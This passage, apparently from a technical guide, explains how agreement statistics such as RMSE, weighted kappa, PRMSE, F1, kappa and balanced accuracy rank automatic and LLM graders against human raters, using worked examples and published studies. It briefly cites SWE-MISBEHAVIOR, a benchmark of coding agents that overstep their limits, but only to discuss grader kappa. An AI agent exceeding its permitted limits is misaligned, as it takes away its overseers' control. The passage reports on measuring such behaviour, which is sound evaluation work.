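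In the same experiments, two versions of the method rank differently by RMSE and by Pearson correlation. One variant received the annotator's own answers to the eight narrower questions but made no adjustment for individual annotators. On simulated conversations, its RMSE was practically the same as that of the full method (0.401 against 0.396), but its correlation was clearly higher (0.476 against 0.401). Fitting a separate rising curve for each annotator then lowered its RMSE to 0.273 and raised its correlation to 0.521. Separate curves can change the order of predictions because they move those for a strict annotator relative to those for a generous one, whereas a single rising curve for everyone would preserve the order.

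### The concordance coefficient and quadratic weighted kappa

Some statistics combine correlation and distance in a single number. The concordance coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, compares the actual squared error with the error one would expect after shuffling the grader's scores at random among the outputs:

$$\rho_c = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{s_x^2 + s_z^2 + (\bar x - \bar z)^2} = \frac{2 r s_x s_z}{s_x^2 + s_z^2 + (\bar x - \bar z)^2}$$

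The coefficient reaches 1 only if every score matches the human score, and is never further from 0 than Pearson's coefficient. For Grader A, the expected error after shuffling is 0.36 + 2.25 + 1.44 = 4.05 and the actual error is 2.25, so the coefficient is 0.444. Grader B gets 0.848 and Grader C gets 0.80. The constant grader gets 0, so the coefficient, unlike RMSE, distinguishes it from Grader A.

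Essay-scoring researchers usually report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered marks. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a mark that is two points off counts four times as much as one that is one point off. It then compares the weighted total with the total expected if the marks had the same frequencies but were unrelated. Both totals are sums of squared errors, so QWK equals the concordance coefficient when both use the same means and variances. The original definition needs a fixed set of marks, but the formula above also works for decimals such as Grader A's.

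The correction to a grader's scores that maximizes QWK differs from the one that minimizes RMSE. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, note that QWK is highest when the grader's scores have the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores. RMSE is lowest when the grader's scores are less spread out than the human scores. For a grader with a correlation of 0.5, matching the human mean and spread gives a QWK of 0.5 and an RMSE of one human standard deviation, no better than giving every response the mean human score. The linear rescaling that minimizes RMSE reduces it to 0.87 standard deviations but also lowers QWK to 0.4.

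### The dispute over weighted kappa

Testing organizations commonly accept an automatic essay grader if its QWK or correlation with human scores is at least 0.70. Casabianca and colleagues trace this rule to guidelines from 2012 and explain that 0.70 corresponds to roughly half of the variance in scores. A Kaggle essay-scoring competition also used QWK as its main statistic.

Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, agree that essay scoring should be evaluated by agreement rather than correlation, but they recommend against every form of kappa. In one simulation they took 5,000 human marks on a five-point scale and moved a quarter of them by two points. This always gives an MAE of 0.5, but kappa varied with the spread of the human marks. In the formula for the concordance coefficient, the mean squared error stays at 1, but the error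 expected by chance shrinks when most essays get a middling mark, so QWK falls.

Yannakoudakis and Cummins favour quadratic weights. When they made individual errors larger and rarer while holding the MAE constant, statistics with quadratic weights fell, as they should if large disagreements are more serious, while statistics with linear weights rose slightly. They recommend using quadratic weights with AC, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. They also suggest reporting a rank correlation to help diagnose errors, because low agreement with a high rank correlation indicates a problem with the scale, as with Grader A.

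Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, show how easily QWK can change. If one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 1 and 3, QWK is 0.50. Replacing both 3s with 4s raises it to almost 0.79, although the raters disagree exactly as before. In another example, two raters both give a 9 to 995 of 1,000 essays and disagree on four of the remaining five. QWK is only 0.49, which is a reasonable warning that the raters hardly agree about the exceptions, even if it looks unfair to a grader that is almost always right. A grader that gave every essay a 9 would do nearly as well on simple agreement.

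Doewes and colleagues also trained graders on essays that two people had marked, combining the two marks in three ways. For one essay question, QWK was 0.675 with the average as the target, 0.682 with the higher mark and 0.702 with the sum, which was the only one to pass the 0.70 threshold. They attribute the gain to the longer scale, but doubling all the scores leaves QWK unchanged, so the difference between the average and the sum probably comes from rounding the averages to whole marks. In their tests, results with linear weights varied less across the three methods, but using linear weights would require a new threshold.

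These objections are strongest against a fixed threshold or a comparison between exams with different spreads of marks, and weaker when several graders score the same essays. For ratings from 1 to 5, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend weighted kappa or another coefficient that accounts for the order of the marks.

### Allowing for errors in the human scores

Every statistic so far treats the human score as the truth. Bland and Altman pointed out that even a perfect new method will disagree with an old one whose readings vary. Researchers in educational testing developed the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) to allow for this variation. It compares the grader's scores with the "true score", the average mark an unlimited number of human raters would give. Nobody can observe this average for any essay, but if two people mark some of the essays independently, their disagreements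 show how much of the variance in human marks is error.

Suppose that single human marks have a variance of 1 and that two people's marks correlate at 0.6. The true scores then have a variance of 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is human error. If the grader's mean squared error against single marks is 0.55, human error accounts for 0.40 of it, and the grader's error against the true scores is only 0.15. PRMSE is the share by which the grader reduces the error of a constant answer:

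$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{0.55 - 0.40}{0.60} = 0.75$$

Without the allowance for human error, the reduction would be 1 − 0.55/1 = 0.45.

Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on their simulated data, with known true scores. They compared one good grader with pairs of human raters whose agreement ranged from poor to high. The uncorrected reduction in error varied from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. PRMSE is therefore useful for comparing graders from different studies, but it ranks graders in the same order as squared error when they are all evaluated against the same human marks.

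PRMSE assumes that human errors are random, average zero and do not depend on the essay. Loukina and colleagues recommend having two people mark at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses, or about 500 if their marks correlate above 0.65. With only 100 such responses and poor human agreement, some PRMSE estimates were around 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1.

PRMSE can also lead to the opposite conclusion from QWK and correlation. Casabianca and colleagues took a grader's scores for one writing task in an English test for schoolchildren and altered them in several ways. One version stretched the scores away from their mean, another added random noise, and a third raised every score by the same amount. The last two columns compare test results that use the grader for this task with results that use only human marks. The average difference is a root mean square on the full test's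 reporting scale. The share of students at the same level comes from a shortened test, in which the task counts for more.

| Scores | Correlation with true scores | QWK | PRMSE | Average difference in test score | Same proficiency level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.993 | 0.896 | 0.986 | 2.50 | 98.8% |
| Stretched | 0.993 | 0.851 | 0.678 | 2.58 | 98.7% |
| Noisy | 0.889 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 5.38 | 97.6% |
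| Raised | 0.993 | 0.783 | 0.661 | 2.90 | 92.2% |

The stretched scores do better than the noisy ones on correlation and QWK but worse on PRMSE. They distorted students' final results less than the noisy scores did. The test's scoring procedure rounds the marks and re-estimates each task's difficulty, which probably offset much of the stretching but could not remove the noise. Raising the scores hardly affected results on the full test, but on the shortened test it put almost 8 percent of students at a different level than human marks would have.

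## Accuracy, F1 and kappa for yes-or-no verdicts

Many graders give only a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether an answer passes, a reply is safe, or an essay meets one criterion of a marking scheme. Each verdict can be a correct yes, a correct no, a yes where people said no, or a no where people said yes, so four counts describe the whole comparison. Accuracy, F1 and kappa combine these counts by different formulas, so they can rank graders differently, especially when one label is rare.

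### The confusion matrix

Evaluators arrange the four counts in a table called a confusion matrix. "Positive" means the label they want to detect, such as "pass" or "unsafe".

| | Grader says yes | Grader says no |
|---|---|---|
| People say yes | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| People say no | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

In the three-grader example, people pass three of the eight items. With the cut-off at 4, Grader A passes all three but also passes two items that people failed, so its counts are TP = 3, FN = 0, FP = 2 and TN = 3. Grader B has TP = 2, FN = 1, FP = 1 and TN = 4, and Grader C has TP = 3, FN = 0, FP = 0 and TN = 5.

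| Statistic | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\frac{TP+TN}{N}$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Precision | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ | 0.60 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| Recall | $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$ | 1.00 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | $\frac{TN}{TN+FP}$ | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 | $\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$ | 0.75 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| Macro F1 | average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no" | 0.75 | 0.733 | 1.00 |
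| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and specificity | 0.80 | 0.733 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | $\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$ | 0.529 | 0.467 | 1.00 |
| Phi | $\frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(FP+TN)(TP+FP)(FN+TN)}}$ | 0.60 | 0.467 | 1.00 |

In the formula for kappa, $p_o$ is the accuracy and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If people say yes to a share $\pi$ of the items (the prevalence) and the grader says yes to a share $\hat\pi$, then $p_e = \pi\hat\pi + (1-\pi)(1-\hat\pi)$. People say yes to 3/8 of the items and Grader A says yes to 5/8, so chance agreement is 0.469. Grader A's accuracy is 0.281 above this, out of a possible 0.531, which gives a kappa of 0.529.

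A and B have the same accuracy for different reasons. A's only problem is its cut-off. Moving it from 4 to 4.4 makes all of A's verdicts correct, because every item that people passed scores at least 4.6 and every other item scores at most 4.2. No cut-off raises B's accuracy above 0.75, because B scores item 6, which people passed, below item 5, which they failed. An evaluator who has only the verdicts cannot tell these two problems apart.

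### Correlations on yes-or-no data

Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's $\tau_b$ coefficients, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal for yes-or-no verdicts. Some papers report several of them as if each added evidence.

For Pearson, write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The human labels then have mean $\pi$ and variance $\pi(1-\pi)$, and the grader's verdicts have mean $\hat\pi$ and variance $\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)$. Their covariance is

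$$\frac{TP}{N} - \pi\hat\pi = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{N^2}$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the formula for phi, which is also the Matthews coefficient. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's computed on ranks. With two values, ranking replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which leaves Pearson's coefficient unchanged.

For Kendall's $\tau_b$, a concordant pair consists of one true positive and one true negative, so there are $TP \cdot TN$ of them. A discordant pair consists of one false positive and one false negative, so there are $FP \cdot FN$. Human labels differ on $(TP+FN)(FP+TN)$ pairs, and the grader's verdicts differ on $(TP+FP)(FN+TN)$. Putting these counts into the formula gives phi again.

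The proof requires the grader and the humans to each use both labels. If either gives every item the same label, all five coefficients are undefined. The proof also requires both sets of judgments to be yes-or-no. Grader A's original scores, which are not yes-or-no, have a $\tau_b$ of 0.775 with the human pass-fail labels, while its yes-or-no verdicts have a $\tau_b$ of 0.60.

Kappa is slightly different. With $a = (TP+FN)(FN+TN)$ and $b = (TP+FP)(FP+TN)$,

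$$\kappa = \frac{2(TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN)}{a+b}, \qquad \phi = \frac{2(TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN)}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The sum $a+b$ is never smaller than $2\sqrt{ab}$, so kappa is never further from 0 than phi. Kappa and phi are equal only if both coefficients are 0 or $a = b$, which happens when the grader passes exactly as many items as people do. Grader B passes three items, like the human raters, so its kappa and phi are both 0.467. Grader A passes five, and its kappa is 18/34 while its phi is 18/30.

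Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting kappa next to phi, because the gap between them shows how much the grader's rate of yes verdicts differs from the human rate. But the gap is not very sensitive, and comparing the two rates directly is simpler. In one of their examples, people give yes verdicts on 50 percent of items and the grader on 60 percent, yet kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408.

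### Rare labels

Rao and Callison-Burch also describe a grader that judges 100 items, ten of which are positive. It finds five of the positives and raises no false alarms, so TP = 5, FN = 5, FP = 0 and TN = 90. The table compares it with a program that always outputs "no".

| | Finds half the positives | Always says no |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| F1 for "yes" | 0.667 | 0 |
| F1 for "no" | 0.973 | 0.947 |
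| Macro F1 | 0.820 | 0.474 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.643 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.688 | undefined |

The useless program's accuracy is only five points lower. Its F1 is low if "yes" is the positive class but high if "no" is, because F1 ignores true negatives, and swapping the labels changes which items those are. A safety team that counts "safe" as the positive class can therefore report an F1 of 0.947 for a program that never detects anything unsafe.

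F1 also treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) points out that this is risky when researchers use language models to choose which papers to read in full. It reports how many relevant papers each model misses, since two models with similar F1 can differ widely in this. Suppose there are 100 relevant papers. One model finds 60 of them and wrongly includes 20 others, while a second finds 90 and wrongly includes 80. Both have an F1 of 0.667, but the first misses 40 relevant papers and the second misses only ten. Researchers can discard irrelevant papers later, but they will probably never see the relevant ones the model missed.

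Accuracy, kappa and phi don't show the direction of the errors either. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, the grader disagreed with the majority of three human raters on four of 200 responses. Each time, it reported that the agent had held back when most of the raters thought it had not. The accuracy of 98 percent is excellent, but only separate counts of each type of error show that all four errors made the agents look more cautious than they were.

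### Macro F1 in medical benchmarks

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests language models on health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a language-model grader decides whether a reply meets each one. HealthBench validates such graders with macro F1, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026) do the same. Both later papers explain that they use it because a strong model meets most criteria and a weak one fails most, so a grader could get high accuracy by favouring the more common label. Macro F1 gives the two labels equal weight.

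These benchmarks use agreement between physicians as a reference point. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) turns this into a pass mark. The grader passes if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the values for three senior physicians, or if its 95 percent confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is easier to meet with a smaller validation set, because the interval is wider.

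*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and compared nine grader settings with physicians' final verdicts on 997 criteria. The physicians judged 48 percent of the criteria as met. With labels this balanced, macro F1 and kappa give practically the same information, and kappa is close to 2 × macro F1 − 1 for all nine settings. Each criterion carries points, and a reply's score depends on the points for the criteria it meets. The settings rank differently when they are compared on these scores instead of on individual verdicts. The table shows four of the settings, with their ranks among the nine in brackets.

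| Grader | Macro F1 | Kappa | MAE of scores | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 (1) | 0.702 (1) | 0.144 (1) | 0.776 (1) | 0.740 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 (2) | 0.700 (2) | 0.187 (4) | 0.652 (8) | 0.692 (7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.846 (4) | 0.693 (4) | 0.184 (3) | 0.719 (2) | 0.780 (1) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low effort | 0.820 (7=) | 0.641 (8) | 0.189 (5) | 0.697 (3) | 0.696 (5) |

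Claude Opus 5.5 almost matches the best grader on single verdicts but ranks second to last on the Pearson correlation of scores. Macro F1 counts every criterion equally, but a mistake on a criterion worth many points can change a score a lot, and mistakes in the same conversation can add up or cancel out. The correlations cover only 77 conversations, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Still, a good macro F1 on criteria is not enough to validate the scores a benchmark reports.

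### The dispute over kappa

Critics of kappa object that it depends on prevalence, the share of items that are positive, as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader detects 90 percent of positive items and correctly rejects 90 percent of negative ones. The table shows how its statistics change as positives become rarer.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
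| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

F1 falls just as steeply as kappa. This weakens the argument Reese and colleagues made, in their study of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, that kappa is preferable to F1 because it copes well with imbalance.

The fall in both statistics reflects a real drop in the share of the grader's flags that are correct. Among 1,000 items at 1 percent prevalence, the grader flags 108, of which only nine are positive. But the grader itself has not changed, so kappa values from data sets with different prevalences are not comparable.

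Some researchers supplement or replace kappa with statistics that stay high when one label dominates. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports two of them alongside kappa. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement to one half, so for yes-or-no verdicts it equals twice the accuracy minus 1. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement to $p_e = 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the two raters' average rate of yes verdicts. Chance agreement therefore shrinks as one label becomes rare, whereas in kappa it grows. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports both statistics but omits kappa because its validation sets deliberately contain mostly one label.

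*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarizes the dispute. Simulations from 2022 found that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than kappa does, but other statisticians object that AC1 assumes a different model of chance and therefore measures something different. The program that always answers no illustrates the objection. When ten of 100 items are positive, it has a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.89, even though it finds none of the positives. Both statistics are therefore poor choices for evaluating a grader meant to find rare cases.

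A low kappa alongside high agreement, often called the kappa paradox, sometimes reflects a real failure to agree on which items to flag. Suppose people flag two items out of 100 and the grader flags two others. They agree on 96 percent of items, but kappa is −0.02, which is fair because the grader missed both items that people flagged. Pairs of physicians who reviewed the criteria for JHealthBench-L had a similar result. They agreed on 93.7 percent of criteria, with a kappa near zero. They raised 68 flags on about 65 criteria, so both physicians in a pair can rarely have flagged the same one. Hisada and colleagues sensibly treat the high agreement as a sign that the criteria were good, not as evidence that the reviewers were consistent.

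*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, found kappas near or below zero for several graders and attributed them largely to rare labels. It also found that the disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, where graders may lose track of what the agent has used. Rare labels can explain why a few errors lower kappa so much, but not why the graders made those errors.

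Pooling different criteria can instead make kappa too high. Suppose a marking scheme has two criteria, and of 100 answers, 80 meet the first and 5 meet the second. A program that always gives yes for the first and no for the second, without reading the answers, has a kappa of 0 on each criterion. On the 200 pooled verdicts its kappa is 0.75, because its fixed verdicts match the usual result for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting both the pooled value and the average over criteria, and labelling each.

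### Balanced accuracy

*Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper from researchers at Meta, starts from a specific use: comparing language models by how often they do something, such as break a safety policy. If a model's true violation rate is $x$, the rate that the grader measures is

$$y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-x)$$

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the recall, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless outputs that the grader flags. When two models differ by $\Delta x$, the grader measures a difference of $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\Delta x$. The factor in brackets is Youden's $J$, a statistic from 1950 for medical tests, and it equals Somers' D for yes-or-no verdicts. A grader with a $J$ of 0.5 halves every true difference. Balanced accuracy is $(J+1)/2$, so it ranks graders identically, and neither depends on prevalence. (The equation can also be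 reversed to correct an estimated rate, which a later section covers.)

The paper gives an example from Meta's safety data, with 83 violations among 1,000 outputs. A sensitive grader finds 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while a strict one finds 47 and raises 69. The second pair of columns in the table shows the same graders' values if half the outputs were violations.

| | Sensitive, 8.3% | Strict, 8.3% | Sensitive, 50% | Strict, 50% |
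|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

On every statistic except balanced accuracy, which grader scores higher depends on the mix of outputs. The sensitive grader finds 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a violation is worse than raising four false alarms. Accuracy and balanced accuracy weight these errors without regard to how much harm each does in practice. Accuracy counts a miss the same as one false alarm, while balanced accuracy counts it the same as about 11, because there are 11 harmless outputs for each violation.

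Even for comparing models, $J$ leaves out the random variation in the measured rates. A rate $y$ measured on $n$ outputs has a standard error of $\sqrt{y(1-y)/n}$, and false alarms usually increase it by pushing a low $y$ towards one half. A grader's ability to detect a small difference between models therefore depends on $J/\sqrt{y(1-y)}$, which equals $\phi/\sqrt{x(1-x)}$. Among graders used on the same models, the one with the highest $\phi$ at the models' violation rate needs the fewest outputs to detect it, and the number needed is proportional to $1/\phi^2$.

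By this reasoning, the sensitive and strict graders are practically equal, with phi values of 0.427 and 0.423. In the paper's second example, 200 of 1,000 outputs are violations. One grader finds 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while another finds 40 and raises none. The first grader has slightly higher balanced accuracy (0.61 versus 0.60), but the second has higher phi (0.41 versus 0.35). The first would need about a third more outputs to detect the same difference.

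The paper also supports balanced accuracy with a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three graders and five models to rank. Choosing the grader with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of the models in 75 percent of scenarios, compared with 71 percent for macro F1, 68 percent for accuracy and 62 percent for F1. The advantage was largest when violations were rare among the labelled examples. But the simulation didn't include phi or kappa. It also drew recall and false-positive rates at random between 0 and 1, so half of the graders were worse than chance, whereas real candidate graders are usually closer in quality.

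Balanced accuracy also assumes that a grader makes errors at the same rate for every model. A grader that is more lenient towards models from its own family biases the comparison, whatever its balanced accuracy. The paper advises choosing the cut-off with the highest $J$ on separate labelled data, so that the final test remains fair.

### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 graders

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared raw agreement and kappa using about 541,000 judgments they collected from 21 language models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has human preferences between chatbot answers, with ties allowed. JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

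On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below the rate of exact matches for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people 84.9 percent of the time and had a kappa of 0.511. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well graders can tell good answers from bad, and they want kappa or a similar statistic to be the main figure reported.

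Chance correction cannot explain the whole gap between accuracy and kappa on MT-Bench, however. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and an accuracy of 0.849 would correspond to a kappa of 0.77. With two equally common verdicts, kappa would be 0.70. Both values are well above the reported 0.51. Accuracy was computed without the comparisons that people judged a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so the two figures cover different sets of items and much of the gap probably comes from how the graders handle ties.

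The graders' order also depended on the benchmark. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the paper's abstract gives 14 as the maximum). This is partly because the 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so small differences change a grader's rank, whereas on JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. The benchmarks also test different abilities, and a grader may prefer the same answers as people but be unable to spot a mathematical error.

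Kappa is uninformative when the correct answer is always in the same position. The usual program for loading RewardBench puts the chosen answer first in every pair, so the correct verdict is always "the first". Accuracy and chance agreement then both equal the share of pairs in which the grader picks the first answer, so kappa is exactly 0 for every grader, however good. After Norman and colleagues randomized the order, the kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

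### Ties and abstentions

When people or graders can answer "tie" or "cannot assess", the evaluator must decide how to handle those answers before computing any statistics. Suppose people prefer one answer in 80 of 100 comparisons and call the other 20 ties. The grader agrees with 60 of the 80 preferences, reverses 10 and calls 10 ties. It calls 5 of the 20 human ties a tie and picks a winner in the other 15.

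| Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Tie is a third verdict, which must match | 65/100 = 0.65 |
| Drop the comparisons that people tied | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Half credit for a tie against a preference | 77.5/100 = 0.775 |
| Drop every comparison that either side tied | 60/70 = 0.857 |

The first figure measures whether the grader recognizes equally good answers, and the second whether it picks the better answer when people see one. The last covers only cases where both the grader and the human pick a winner, so declaring ties in uncertain cases can raise it. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) uses half credit and then corrects for chance with a weighted kappa, on the reasoning that a tie is a smaller mistake than picking the wrong winner.

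Rao and Callison-Burch make the same point about abstentions. In their table of 100 items, the source of three accuracies in the first section, kappa is 0.416 if the evaluator drops items with a "cannot assess", 0.394 if that answer counts as a "no", and 0.370 if it stays a third label. The first value covers only 70 items. It estimates the grader's performance on all 100 only if abstentions are unrelated to difficulty, which is unlikely because graders and people tend to abstain on hard cases. The second value suits a system that treats an unassessable answer as a failure, but it does not distinguish a grader that abstains from one that answers "no". The third takes into account whether the grader abstains on the same items as people. With three labels, the evaluator should also state how serious each kind of confusion is, since mistaking "cannot assess" for "no" may matter less than mistaking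 "yes" for "no".

A grader that may abstain therefore needs at least two figures, its accuracy on the items it judged and its coverage, the share of items it judged. Suppose a grader would be right on 80 of 100 items if it had to answer every time. If it abstains on 30 items, half of which it would have got wrong, its accuracy rises to 65/70, or 93 percent, though its judgment has not improved. Abstaining is useful if people can judge the other 30 items, but the 93 percent is misleading if reported without the 70 percent coverage.

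*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a way to control this trade-off. The evaluator sets a maximum share of wrong verdicts among those the grader gives, and the method uses labelled examples to set how confident the grader must be before its verdict counts. Uncertain cases go to a second mode of evaluation, which lets the grader judge more items than if it abstained straight away. In all tested settings, the observed share of wrong verdicts stayed at or below the chosen limit. The method needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers, which some commercial models do not provide.

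## Comparing single outputs, inputs or whole systems

An evaluator has to decide, before computing a statistic, whether to pool all the outputs, compare them within each input or each system, or average each system's scores first. When Gao and colleagues ranked 32 graders on the SummEval news summaries, changing this grouping altered the ranking more than switching between Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation did.

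### The four groupings

As before, $x_{ij}$ is the grader's score for system $i$ on input $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the human score. There are $N$ systems and $M$ inputs, and $c$ is any agreement statistic, such as Pearson's correlation.

| Grouping | Formula | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $c\big((x_{ij})_{i,j},\ (z_{ij})_{i,j}\big)$ | whether scores match across all outputs |
| Within each input | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} c\big((x_{ij})_{i},\ (z_{ij})_{i}\big)$ | whether the grader finds the better of several answers to one input |
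| Within each system | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c\big((x_{ij})_{j},\ (z_{ij})_{j}\big)$ | whether it finds the inputs on which a system did badly |
| Whole systems | $c\big((\bar x_{i})_{i},\ (\bar z_{i})_{i}\big)$, where $\bar x_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_{ij}$ and likewise for $\bar z_i$ | whether it finds the better system |

Papers use overlapping names for these groupings. Gao and colleagues call the third one "item level", but the organizers of WMT, the machine translation competition, use "group-by-item" for the second. "Segment level", the usual term in translation research, can mean any of the first three. If a paper gives only one of these names, readers can't be sure which grouping it used.

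The three-grader example shows how much the grouping can matter. Suppose system P wrote the odd-numbered items and system Q the even-numbered ones, and that items 1 and 2 answer the same input, items 3 and 4 the next, and so on. People give P an average of 2.75 and Q 3.25. The table shows Pearson's correlation under each grouping.

| Grouping | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.00 | 0.856 | 0.861 |
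| Within each system | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Within each input | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole systems | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Grader B is the closest of the three to the human scores, and its pooled correlation is practically the same as C's. But it gives P an average of 3.0 and Q an average of 2.75, so anyone who used it to choose a system would choose the wrong one. (With two systems, a correlation within an input or between whole systems can only be 1, −1 or undefined. C's value of 1.00 within inputs comes from a single input, because C or the human raters tied the two answers on the other three.)

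### What pooling can reward

Pooling compares answers to different inputs, and some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two systems each answer an easy question and a hard one. People score the answers to the easy question 4 and 5, and the answers to the hard question 1 and 2. A grader that uses only the questions gives 5, 5, 1 and 1. Its pooled Pearson correlation is $12/\sqrt{10 \times 16} = 0.95$, although it cannot distinguish between answers to the same question. Another grader always scores the better answer to a question higher but ignores how hard the question is. It gives 2, 4, 2 and 4, and its pooled correlation is only 0.32.

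The reason is that the covariance in the numerator of Pearson's formula has two parts:

$$\text{cov}(x,z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\text{cov}_j(x,z) + \text{cov}(\bar x_{\cdot j},\ \bar z_{\cdot j})$$

The first part is the average covariance among answers to the same input. The second is the covariance across inputs between the average scores $\bar x_{\cdot j}$ and $\bar z_{\cdot j}$ for each input $j$. For the grader that reads only the questions, the first part is 0 and the second is 3. For the other grader, the first is 0.5 and the second is 0. Pooled Pearson adds the two parts, so it cannot show which kind of skill a grader has.

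The same split gives the highest pooled correlation that a grader can reach without reading any outputs, which is the square root of the share of human variance that lies between inputs. In the example, that share is 2.25 out of 2.5, or 90 percent, and $\sqrt{0.9}$ is about 0.95. Correlations within each system have the same weakness because they also compare answers to different inputs, and the grader that reads only the questions gets 1.00 on them.

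### The experimental case for pooling

Pooled Pearson still did best when Gao and colleagues applied the two tests described earlier to each combination of the four groupings and three coefficients. The first number in each cell is an average p-value, which shows how clearly the statistic separates graders (lower is better). The second is a Kendall correlation between the grader rankings from two halves of the inputs, which shows how stable the ranking is (higher is better).

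| Grouping | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107 / 0.774 | 0.118 / 0.770 | 0.125 / 0.753 |
| Within each input | 0.128 / 0.768 | 0.150 / 0.738 | 0.149 / 0.739 |
| Within each system | 0.168 / 0.653 | 0.180 / 0.643 | 0.192 / 0.618 |
| Whole systems | 0.136 / 0.698 | 0.339 / 0.485 | 0.381 / 0.486 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that comparing whole systems is the weakest grouping overall. That is true with the rank coefficients, but with Pearson, comparing whole systems beats every comparison within systems on both measures. Most of the data sets have too few systems for ranks to work well. Twenty of the 30 have only five or six. With five systems and no ties, Kendall's coefficient has just 11 possible values, so many of the 32 graders must get the same one.

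They also criticize whole-system comparisons because the results hardly change when a grader uses a finer scale. They had GPT-4-Turbo score each output up to ten times and averaged the scores, which allows more distinct values. This raised the Pearson and Spearman correlations under the other three groupings, but Kendall's coefficient and the whole-system results stayed almost the same. The unchanged whole-system results probably don't show a flaw in the grouping, because a system's average over a hundred or more inputs is already fine-grained, even if every single score is a whole number.

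Neither test can show that a ranking of graders is correct. A grader that reads only the inputs would do equally well on both halves of them, because each half contains easy and hard inputs, so its high rank would be stable but undeserved.

### Sentinel graders

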